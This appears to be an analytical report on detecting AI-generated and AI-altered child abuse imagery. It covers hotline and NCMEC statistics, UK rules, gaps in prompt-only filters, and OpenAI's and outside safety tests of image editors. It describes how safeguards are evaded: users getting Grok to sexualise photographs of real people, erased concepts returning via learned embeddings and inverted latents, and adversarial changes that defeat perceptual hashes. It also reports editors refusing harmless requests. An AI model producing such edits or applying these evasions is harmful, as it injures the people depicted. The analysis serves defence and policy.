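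Wilde argues that legislators should treat matching against known images separately from detecting new ones, because testers can measure errors in matching against a list of confirmed images. This is possible in principle, but independent researchers have no access to the operational lists and have to test on substitute pictures. As a result, neither side can yet say how often these systems would wrongly match the private photographs of the people they scan.

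## What do hotlines, platforms and regulators see in practice?

Hotlines and clearinghouses are finding more AI-generated abuse images, but no public figure gives the share of known images that matching misses because a model has altered them. The published figures count images assessed by analysts, reports filed by companies and entries on hash lists. The largest and most quoted, 1.5 million "generative AI" reports in the United States in 2025, consists mostly of possible matches in training data, not generated images.

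### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

Between January and June 2026, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 6,310 abuse images of children that had been made with AI. That is 40% more than in all of 2025, for which *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives a total of 4,512. The IWF's 2025 data page, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, gives a slightly higher total of 4,586. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) implies the same total, with 8,029 images and videos, of which 3,443 were videos.

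The difference of 74 between the two totals is unexplained. The 4,586 include 180 grids of several smaller pictures, but leaving those out would give 4,406, which doesn't match the other total. The IWF also assessed 81 non-photographic AI images, which it counted separately. The IWF may have corrected its records between March, when Jacques wrote, and October. The choice of total makes little difference to the increase, which is 38% with the higher total and 40% with the lower one.

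The choice of comparison year matters more. Jacques reports that the combined number of AI images and videos rose by 14% in 2025, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. If the rest of 2024 resembled its first half, when the IWF found two videos, very few of those 7,000 were videos. (The Japan Times reported 1,286 videos for the first half of 2025.) The number of AI images would then have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The count for the first half of 2026 was higher than the low total for 2025, but probably still below the total for 2024. The full year will pass both if the pace continues.

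AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. It made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images recorded in 2025 and about 5% of the 63,682 videos the IWF confirmed as criminal.

All these figures count what analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. One large collection can raise a year's total. Analysts must also recognise which images are AI-generated, and the IWF reports that the polished look that used to reveal many of them is no longer a reliable sign. Generated images that pass for photographs are missing from the AI count.

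The size of the increase also depends on what is counted. The 400% increase that The Japan Times reported for the first half of 2025 refers to webpages with AI material, which rose from 42 to 210. The number of videos on those pages increased more than 600-fold.

None of the totals separates altered versions of known images from entirely new ones. The IWF often sees new images of victims who already appear in known ones, but a new scene with the same person shouldn't match the old image's fingerprint. An analyst would have to compare each AI image with its source, if it has one, to tell whether matching had failed.

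### Young people who report faked pictures of themselves

Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets people under 18 in the UK report nude or sexual pictures of themselves. Since 2025, they have been able to say whether they believe a picture is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives figures for the service.

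| Reports with at least some imagery that the child believed was fake | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 397 | 420 |
| Analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold | 221 | 268 |

In 2025 the service received 1,894 reports and confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 of them. Suspected fakes appeared in about a fifth of both the total reports and the confirmed cases.

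The analysts confirm the pictures' legal status, not how they were made. The child judges whether the picture is fake, and the category includes ordinary image editing as well as AI. 420 is the number of reports, not images, since one report can contain several pictures. It may also differ from the number of children.

Many of these pictures have no original on any hash list. If someone alters an ordinary photograph of a child, even a perfect fingerprint would have nothing to match the fake against. Failing to block the first upload is therefore not a miss in the sense used for the tests on altered copies. Later uploads can be blocked once an image has been reported. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, the charity computes hashes of reported images that meet the threshold and shares them with internet companies for this purpose.

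### What is in the 1.5 million "generative AI" reports?

US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the clearinghouse NCMEC runs. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the CyberTipline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) explains that these reports can involve an AI-generated picture, a chat or any other activity in which AI played some part.

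The table shows how NCMEC divides the 2025 total.

| What the report concerned | Reports | Evidence of a generated image? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | Over 12,000 | No |
| A user uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | Over 30,000 | Of an attempt only |
| A user engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, with no text prompt included | Over 145,000 | In some cases, but NCMEC gives no number |
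| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 | Yes |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 | No |
| AI's role unclear | Over 133,000 | Unknown |

About three quarters of the reports concern pictures that companies found in training data. Uploads to AI services and other uses of existing files account for about 175,000, or 12%. Only 7,000, less than 0.5%, clearly concern generated output.

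NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also counts 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI material. This is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table, and four fifths of it comes from the last group. NCMEC describes this group in one place as using AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file and in another as altering or manipulating one. If engaging includes merely giving a file to an AI service, some of these reports may not involve an altered image. They still show that existing abuse images often reach AI services as inputs. A service that checks uploads can compare them with a hash list before any model has changed them.

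The categories add up to about 1.43 million, roughly 70,000 short of the 1.5 million total. Rounding could explain part of the gap. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) covers an index by Childlight, a child-safety research institute. Childlight, citing NCMEC data, counts over 400,000 AI-linked reports, which is about what remains after subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the total. The article also says that, according to NCMEC, AI's role was unclear in more than 200,000 reports, about 70,000 more than the 133,000 in NCMEC's own breakdown. The missing reports may therefore belong in the unclear group.

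Counts of files also differ greatly from counts of reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had labelled just over 11,000. One report can contain many files, so 158,000 files over three years are consistent with only 7,000 reports in the clearest category for 2025.

The latest full breakdown is for 2025. For the early months of 2026, NCMEC reports only that Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI were sending more usable information.

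### Amazon's matches in training data

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about their reports, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) why NCMEC's total of generative AI reports is misleading. The reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for newly generated images, text requests, uploads of known images and matches in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon.

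News coverage treated these reports as a wave of AI-generated abuse images. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* cited another half-year count from NCMEC, a rise from 6,835 to 440,419, and presented it as growth in AI-related exploitation. Bloomberg did not establish until January 2026 that all 380,000 Amazon reports came from comparing training data with hashes of known abuse images. According to Amazon, none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The company also told Engadget, for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it knew of no case in which its models had generated abuse material.

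Many of the matches were also false. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately used a loose threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC could not check the reports because they contained neither the picture nor its code. It learned of the false matches only shortly before the article appeared. The 1.1 million is therefore a count of possible matches, not confirmed abuse images.

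A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because a developer loses almost nothing by discarding an innocent picture. It makes much less sense for reports to a clearinghouse that passes them to the police. With so many pictures to compare, even a low false-match rate produces many false matches, so a person needs to look at each match before anyone counts it as an abuse image.

The case is rare public evidence of how matching performs at this scale, but it concerns only false matches. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how many of the 1.1 million were correct or how many altered copies went unmatched.

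### Listing a generated image

An analyst can add a generated image to a hash list in the same way as a photograph. The IWF puts AI images that are indistinguishable from photographs on its main list because UK law treats them as photographs. Cartoons and other non-photographic images go on a separate list. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* counts 317,101 images and videos added to the hash list that year. The 8,029 realistic AI images and videos would make up only about 2.5% of those additions even if all of them were included.

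Once an image's hash is on the list, perceptual hashing works the same way whether a camera or a model produced the image. The hash should tolerate compression and resizing about as well for a generated picture as for a photograph.

But each entry covers only one picture and its close copies. If a model generates 50 different pictures and an analyst finds one, a platform that uses the list can block copies of that one but won't recognize the other 49. Matching therefore limits how far a generated image recirculates, but cannot stop its first appearance. Someone has to find the image, judge it and distribute its code before platforms can use the list to block copies, and NCMEC's analysts review each picture at least three times before listing it.

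Much of the problem is still recirculated material. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, so more than half were repeats. Almost three quarters of the 26.3 million videos were also repeats. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years. If generated images come to circulate in the same way, adding them to hash lists early will prevent many later uploads.

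How much hash matching prevents depends on who uses the lists. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, while just over 300 companies filed reports that year. Some companies outside the 78 may use another organisation's list. NCMEC's Take It Down service also accepts AI-generated pictures from the people shown in them. In 2025 it received over 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos, a total that combines real and generated material.

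### Ofcom's rules of November 2026

The rules Ofcom finalised on 16 November 2026 extend its hash-matching recommendations to more services. The minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), describes two separate measures against abuse images. Relevant providers, now including pornography services on which users share content, should use hash matching to detect known material. They should also use "proactive technology", which in practice means tools such as classifiers, to detect previously unidentified images. Ofcom also recommends hash matching for illegal terrorist material.

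The Online Safety Act requires providers to protect users, and Ofcom's codes set out measures they can take to meet that duty, although Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) says sites and apps must make the changes. The new measures are not yet in force and will take effect in early 2027 at the earliest. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the final codes.

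Murray does not mention altered images. He describes hash matching as a comparison with a database of known illegal material, without specifying how much change a match should tolerate or how many copies a system may miss. The first measure should catch a lightly altered copy if the provider uses a perceptual hash. A re-rendered copy that no longer matches is effectively new material to the system, so only the second measure could catch it, and a provider that uses only the first would miss it.

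Official descriptions of hash matching for intimate images shared without consent are inconsistent about what counts as a match. Ofcom, which recommended the measure in May 2026, said it finds "the same or similar versions" of a listed image. The UK government's explanatory memorandum, *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, describes it as detecting identical images. A cryptographic hash would fit the government's description, but it would miss a copy saved in another format. Ofcom's wording is closer to what a perceptual hash does, but "similar" could mean anything from a recompressed photograph to a repainted one.

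Ofcom's enforcement has focused on whether services use perceptual hash matching. The SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* reports that two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, introduced it after Ofcom raised concerns, and that Ofcom then took no further action. Getting a service to start matching probably removes far more known images than improving a fingerprint would. These cases don't show how well the matching works on images altered by generative edits.

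### The missing measurement

To measure the miss rate for generative edits, investigators would need to know how many altered copies of known images people uploaded during some period, and how many of those the system matched. If it matched H copies and missed M, the miss rate is

M / (H + M)

The number of altered copies that matched and the number that did not are both hard to get. Matches include ordinary copies as well as altered ones, and a match alone does not show which is which. Altered copies that failed to match are mixed in with new images, and many may never be noticed.

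Suppose a platform matches 900 altered copies and user reports reveal another 100 that it missed. The miss rate appears to be 10%. If a further 400 went unnoticed, the true rate is 500 out of 1,400, or 36%. When the number of matches is known, the misses that people happen to find give only a lower limit on the miss rate.

NCMEC's count of unique images also doesn't show how many altered copies go unrecognised. NCMEC uses hash matching and staff analysis to separate repeats from new images, so an altered copy that neither recognised would be counted as unique. If 1% of the 13.9 million unique images were such copies, there would be 139,000 of them.

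NCMEC or a hotline could estimate the number of misses from a random sample of images that failed to match. Analysts would search for a listed original behind each image, using aids such as more tolerant fingerprints and their knowledge of earlier cases. They would also need to compare a sample of matched images with their listed originals to see which ones a model had altered. The work would be slow and distressing, and analysts would still miss originals they didn't recognise, but it would give the first field estimate.

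Better reporting forms would make the work easier. Pfefferkorn points out that the CyberTipline's interface for companies has no specific field for a perceptual hash or a PhotoDNA match identifier. NCMEC told her it was in the early stages of a multi-year modernisation that should allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still decide how much to disclose. Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material. These would make the totals much easier to interpret. To calculate a miss rate, investigators would also need to know whether the original was on the hash list when someone uploaded the altered copy.

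## Why do safeguards that read only the text prompt miss image inputs?

A prompt filter reads the text of a user's request and blocks the request if it is forbidden. This suits a generator that makes pictures from text alone, because the user has to describe the whole picture in words. An image editor also takes an image input, the picture to be edited, which a prompt filter does not read. The same words can be harmless with one picture but request abuse material with another.

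NCMEC's 2025 reports showed that existing abuse images often reach AI tools as image inputs. Other cases begin with an ordinary photograph of a real person, which is not on any hash list.

### Where a service can check a request

A service can check the text, the uploaded picture, the two together, and the finished result. It can also limit what the model itself will draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes safeguards at all of these points. (A system card is a developer's own account of a model and its safety tests.)

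A language model first checks each request against OpenAI's policies and refuses forbidden ones before the image model runs. Image classifiers then examine the uploaded picture, and a combined analysis of picture and text is meant to detect malicious edits. A "safety reasoning model", which takes in both text and images, monitors everything that goes into the image model. If any input breaks the rules, the system doesn't generate a picture. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

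A developer can limit the model itself by removing harmful pictures from the training data, or by training the model to refuse or forget a subject. OpenAI says it uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data.

### What the text leaves out

Whether an edit is harmful depends on both the text prompt and the uploaded picture. A prompt filter reads only the text, so it gives the same answer for a given prompt whatever the picture shows.

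Suppose 10,000 people send an AI image editor the same short request to improve an image, and 20 of them attach abuse images. A filter that reads only the text can either allow the request and miss all 20, or block it and refuse 9,980 legitimate users. Training the filter on more text won't help, because nothing in the text separates the two groups.

A check on the uploaded picture would catch those 20, but not a harmful edit of a harmless photograph. Users rarely need to write who is in a photograph or how old that person is, because the photograph shows it. An edit that would be acceptable for an invented adult can be a crime when the photograph shows a child. The text and the photograph may each pass a separate filter, so recognizing the harmful request requires checking them together.

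### What each check covers

The table shows what each check could catch. A "yes" means that the check has the information it needs, not that it always succeeds.

| Check | Known image uploaded | Altered known image uploaded | Ordinary photograph of a real person | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Only if the words reveal the harm | Only if the words reveal the harm | Only if the words reveal the harm | Yes |
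| Hash check on the upload | Yes | In part | No | Nothing to check |
| Classifier on the upload | Yes, if the harm is visible | Yes, if the harm is visible | No | Nothing to check |
| Text and picture together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same as a prompt filter |
| Training the model to refuse or forget | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Often |
| Classifier on the output | Yes, if the result looks harmful | Yes, if the result looks harmful | Yes, if the result looks harmful | Yes, if the result looks harmful |

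A hash match on an upload means that someone has already confirmed the picture as illegal, which no other check in the table can show. The table entry for altered copies is "in part" because fingerprints match copies with small local edits much more reliably than copies with large ones.

A classifier does not need the original image, so it can catch an altered copy that no longer matches the original's fingerprint, but it makes errors of its own. A classifier that checks the output can catch a harmful image however the user asked for it, but the service must first pay to generate the image.

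None of these checks can establish whether an adult in a photograph agreed to a sexual edit, because neither the picture nor the text is reliable evidence of consent. A service that can't verify consent another way has to refuse such edits of real people or accept that some of them will be abuse.

### Removing a concept by its name

Developers of open models have a particular reason to build safeguards into the model itself, because anyone can download the model and run it without the filters around it. One such safeguard, concept erasure, retrains a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity or a particular artist's style.

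*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) uses ESD, an early erasure method, to explain the usual approach. ESD aims for a new model θ* that satisfies

P_θ*(x) ∝ P_θ(x) / P_θ(c | x)^η

Here P_θ(x) is the original model's probability of producing picture x, P_θ(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model was equally likely to produce two pictures, one with a 90% probability of showing the concept and the other with 1%. With η at 1, the new model is 90 times as likely to produce the second picture as the first.

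The formula covers every picture of the concept, regardless of how the user asked for it, but ESD's training adjusts only how the network responds to the numbers that encode a word for the concept. This makes the word less effective at producing the picture. An image editor also takes an uploaded photograph, which enters the network as a partly noised starting point or as guidance. Retraining can have some effect on how the network responds to the photograph, because text and image inputs may share the weights it changes, but nothing in the method ensures that it does.

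*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* calls this reliance on text a significant limitation, because a word only imperfectly conveys what a concept looks like. Later methods still mostly rely on text. *VisualErase* (2026) explains that many of them redirect the model towards a different subject when the prompt mentions the forbidden one. Some change the cross-attention layers, through which the text guides the picture, and others extend the erasure to related wording or train against prompts designed to defeat it. These improvements make the safeguard cover more text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also includes some methods that work on pictures, for example by damaging the model's ability to reconstruct the concept.

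*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested existing concept erasure methods against text prompts and two other kinds of input: learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand in for a word, and inverted latents, which are noise patterns derived from an existing picture. The methods worked well against text prompts. With the other two inputs, the supposedly erased concept reappeared more than 90% of the time when the testers had full access to the model.

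That level of access is realistic for an open model but not for a company's online service, where users can't supply such inputs directly. If an inverted latent comes from a picture that already shows the concept, the model may be copying it from that picture rather than using what it learned in training. The difference matters little for a safeguard, because the user gets the forbidden picture either way.

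Filtering the training data does not depend on names. Runway, a video and image company, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it combines hash matching, classifiers and moderation by language models to keep sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training data. A model trained without such pictures should be worse at producing new ones, whatever the input. But the upload check is still necessary because the model may reproduce what an uploaded picture shows. Developers train editing models to preserve the parts of a picture that the user hasn't asked to change.

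### How OpenAI tests its checks

ChatGPT has been able to edit uploaded pictures since at least March 2025, when OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described a model that could "take images as inputs and transform them". OpenAI says the system has included image and text classifiers since that launch. The card for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, already describes a monitor on both uploaded and finished pictures.

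The company tested version 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. It ran them through the complete system for each of the version's two models, Sunburst and Flare. The table gives the share of prompts for which the system showed the user an unsafe picture.

| Test prompts | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5, Sunburst | Images 2.5, Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
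| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| "Other", including image-based requests | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

With Sunburst, 77% of the prompts led to a safe picture, and the checks stopped about 95% of the rest. Ordinary users send far fewer prompts like these, so the rate of unsafe pictures in normal use should be well below 1%.

OpenAI reports that none of the differences in how often unsafe pictures were shown is statistically significant, so the improvement over version 2.0 is less certain than it looks. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with four failures for the old version, one for Sunburst and two for Flare. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%.

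The card gives no separate result for uploaded pictures. It groups "image-based requests" under "Other" with religious figures, fabricated depictions of real people and attempts to defeat the safeguards. A reader can't tell from the 1.64% whether the system handles uploads better or worse than text, a comparison that would show how much the image checks contribute.

OpenAI says it matches images against hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which come from its own child-safety team and from a library vetted by Thorn, a US nonprofit. It also runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to find possible new CSAM. These checks correspond to the second and third rows of the coverage table.

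Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can add the same protection. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that they use hash matching and classifiers, and points them to PhotoDNA, PDQ, and hash lists from NCMEC and the IWF. NCMEC offers a hash list for AI-generated abuse images as well as lists for other known material.

### An outside test of four editors

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much image editors' decisions depend on the picture and how much on the text. Its benchmark, EditSafetyBench, contains 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures in 11 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and politics. Half the pictures came from people and half from AI models, but the source made little difference to most of the results.

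The team paired every picture with the same nine requests. Three were neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three asked the editor to obscure sensitive content, and three asked for something harmful. Because the wording was identical for safe and unsafe pictures, any difference in the decisions had to come from the pictures.

The tests covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor, one online and one run on the team's own computers. This table shows the share of requests each system blocked.

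| Picture and request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, online | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral request | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral request | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe picture, request to obscure content | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Safe picture, harmful request | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful request | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

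Gemini and GPT responded mainly to the text. They blocked more than 80% of harmful requests, at nearly the same rate for safe and unsafe pictures. They let unsafe pictures through more than three quarters of the time when the request was neutral.

However, "vision-blind" is too strong. With neutral requests, unsafe pictures roughly doubled Gemini's block rate and tripled GPT's. Safe pictures on sensitive subjects also led to more refusals than everyday photographs did. Gemini blocked 10.9% of harmless requests on the safe but sensitive pictures and 3.6% on 200 everyday photographs, while GPT blocked 7.0% and 0.7%. The team reports 14.0% instead of 10.9% for Gemini because it includes requests to obscure content in unsafe pictures.

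The online Qwen service shows the opposite pattern. It blocked 11% to 12% of requests with unsafe pictures, whatever the text asked for, and at most about 2% of those with safe ones. These figures point to an image check, although Yang and colleagues take them as a sign of basic text filtering. The local version, which uses the model underlying the online service, blocked nothing. The online service's protection was therefore in the software around the model, and someone running the model privately would not have it.

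All three online systems did much better on sexual pictures. Across all nine requests, GPT allowed 14.8% of those with unsafe sexual pictures and Gemini allowed 24.4%, while the online Qwen service blocked 61.9%. If GPT and Gemini refused every harmful request, they allowed at most 22% and 37% of the other requests respectively, compared with nearly 80% across all the unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues attribute the better results to the long development of classifiers for nudity and sex. The results show that image checks are practical. The benchmark has no category for child abuse material, and sexual pictures are the closest category it has.

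In other categories, the decisions were hard to reconcile with the companies' rules. The team interpreted OpenAI's policy as prohibiting political content and Google's as not addressing it. Yet GPT allowed 70.4% of requests with unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed 34.8%.

Not every allowed neutral request is a failure. A newspaper may have good reason to brighten a battlefield photograph, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer is debatable, though they score refusal as the better outcome. There is no such debate about a known abuse image, because a service should stop any edit of it. The systems also refused about a fifth of requests to obscure content in unsafe pictures, even though such edits would usually reduce the harm.

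The team recorded whether the systems returned a picture, not whether that picture was harmful. The nine requests are a small sample of what users write, and GPT's refusals varied considerably between harmful requests that scored the same on a text-moderation test. OpenAI and Google have released newer systems than those in the benchmark, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT Images 2.5. But the set-up would work well for testing it and supply the comparison between text and uploads that OpenAI's card leaves out.

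### Grok and photographs of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using Grok, a chatbot from xAI, to turn photographs of real people, many of them women and children, into sexualised images. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes this in detail.

Grok's public account on X had been able to edit pictures since about April 2025. In July, xAI introduced a model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button sent users to Grok's website to make the edit. Users could also ask the public account for an edit in a conversation on X, where everyone could see the result.

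The number of sexualised images is uncertain. News reports put it at 1.8 million between 29 December and 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million for the same period, including more than 23,000 of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the 23,000 as a count of CSAM, but it is an estimate of sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition. The Commissioner took no position on the number. X and xAI did not deny that such images existed.

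xAI told the Commissioner that it already had safeguards before the episode. They included filters on inputs and outputs, with classifiers that looked for particular keywords, and hash lists from NCMEC and other organisations. The hash lists could do nothing about an ordinary photograph that someone had posted of themselves. According to the companies, users deliberately got round the other safeguards with wording that seemed innocuous. A keyword filter is weak against this, because the photograph supplies most of the meaning. Weak text filtering can't be the whole explanation, though, since an effective filter on the finished pictures would have stopped them regardless of the wording.

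The companies began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI stopped the public account from responding to requests for sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it extended the block on such requests to the other versions of Grok. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X* quotes the company's announcement that users, paying or not, could no longer edit real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Limiting image generation to subscribers makes users easier to identify, but it does not make a harmful edit less likely to succeed.

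X later said that these measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that X had not given the original total. An outside group, AI Forensics, found a larger drop in the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing, from more than half of its sample around New Year to close to 10% in mid-January. That share includes images that break no rule, and it can fall even if the total number of such images does not.

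In June 2026 the Commissioner found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law. They had not obtained valid consent from the people in the pictures, and no reasonable person would consider this use of their photographs appropriate. The companies argued that users were mainly responsible. The Commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool. The Commissioner accepted that verifying consent might well be impractical on such a service, but said the companies then needed effective safeguards to prevent sexualised edits.

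The companies had also underestimated the risk before launch. In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk given its existing safeguards, and it did not assess the public account separately. X did not update its own assessment to cover the July model until March 2026.

By the time of the findings, xAI had improved its detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing. It was also developing a system that would consider the context of a prompt. The Commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to annual independent audits with statistics on effectiveness. The Commissioner considered the matter unresolved because the companies had not yet shown that the new measures worked.

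The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (October 2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article doesn't give the tests' dates or success rate, so it can't show how much the safeguards had improved since January.

Two other investigations remain open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which began on 12 January, now focuses on whether X met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. As of 14 October, Ofcom had not even issued a provisional finding that X had broken the law. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

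On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess such risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for making nude images of people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule more than it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act.

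## Can fingerprints be made more robust?

Developers can make a fingerprint more robust to a change if they can generate many examples of it for training, or define it precisely enough to prove guarantees about it. They can train on generative edits, but nobody has yet proved that a fingerprint will survive one.

The established way to make fingerprints more robust is to train the model on altered copies. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) showed that slight changes to a picture can prevent or force a NeuralHash match. Adversarial training and mathematical guarantees are responses to attacks of this kind.

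### Training on altered copies

Meta's copy detector SSCD learned from pictures without any labels, as Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, explain. The software takes a batch of 4,096 pictures and makes two randomly altered versions of each, perhaps cropping one and blurring the other. The network turns all 8,192 versions into vectors. Training pulls the two vectors from the same picture together and pushes the others away, which is why it is called contrastive. For version i and its partner j, the penalty is

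ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ exp(s_ik / τ) ]

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over every version k except i itself, and τ is a constant set to 0.05. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.70 and the batch contains only one other picture. If that picture's similarity is 0.50, the penalty is about 0.02. If it is 0.68, the penalty is 0.51. Training therefore concentrates on the pictures that the network comes closest to confusing.

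A platform also needs one threshold that works for every kind of picture. Pizzi and colleagues added a second penalty, which rises steeply when vectors from two unrelated pictures are close together. It spreads the vectors more evenly, so that a given similarity means much the same for a beach as for a face. This raised SSCD's score on the 2021 challenge images from 0.33 to 0.50 (1 is perfect), the largest gain from any step. With too much weight on this penalty, training still spread the vectors evenly but no longer placed copies near their originals.

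Adding rotations, text, emoji and compression to the original set of crops, flips, colour changes and blur also raised the score, to 0.56, and blending pictures together to imitate partial copies raised it to 0.57. None of these alterations replaces detail with different but plausible detail, the kind of change that made SSCD fail on re-rendered pictures.

Training a fingerprint to ignore a type of edit makes it worse at distinguishing images that differ mainly in that way. SSCD learned to ignore captions, so it is imprecise on pictures that consist entirely of text. By the same logic, a fingerprint trained to ignore a replaced face would have trouble telling apart two people photographed in the same pose.

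Semantic features have a similar drawback. They change little when an image is rearranged, but two photographs of the same thing also share them. In an early experiment by Pizzi and colleagues, giving more weight to spreading the vectors apart improved copy detection but made the network worse at classification, which depends on placing images of the same kind of thing, such as dogs, near each other.

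Even SSCD may match separate photographs of the same landmark. Such errors were rare among the product photographs in the October 2026 benchmark, but they may be more common with landmarks because tourists often take photographs from the same spot.

### Adversarial training and DINOHash

Adversarial training adds deliberate attacks to the alterations a fingerprinting network is trained on. At each step, software searches for a small change to the picture that shifts its fingerprint as far as possible, and training then adjusts the network to reduce that shift.

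*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to make DINOHash, which is designed to trace generated pictures to their source. DINOHash combines the 768 numbers that DINOv2 produces for a picture into 96 largely unrelated ones and records whether each is positive or negative.

Their first attempt asked only that an attacked picture x′ get the same code as the original x. The network satisfied this by giving every picture the same code. The team then compared each attacked picture's code with the one that the untrained hash, H_orig, had given the original:

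minimise over H: Σ max ‖H(x′) − H_orig(x)‖

The maximum is over all permitted changes to x, and the sum is over the training pictures. Since H_orig gives different pictures different codes, the new hash has to as well.

In the team's own attack test, DINOHash scored 62.0% and NeuralHash 0.1%. When the team doubled the permitted change to each pixel, DINOHash's score rose to 64.8%. An attacker allowed larger changes can still make the smaller ones, so the true worst-case score cannot have risen, and the attack must have missed some changes that would have worked. Sun and colleagues, who allowed larger changes, later evaded DINOHash every time with full knowledge of it and 15.6% of the time with queries alone.

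DINOHash also did poorly on ordinary alterations. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, it ranked the right original first for 76.9% of altered copies but found only 23.7% at the strict threshold. The full vector from DINOv2-B, a version of the network DINOHash is built on, found 65.0%. DINOHash's short code probably explains part of the gap, although a 256-bit code from the smaller DINOv2 still found 51.9%. Adversarial training may also have contributed, but the benchmark did not include DINOHash without it, so the two effects can't be separated.

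The developers' own results look better partly because they calculated the false-match rate instead of measuring it on real photographs. They assumed that a code's bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which was clearly false for NeuralHash's codes for faces.

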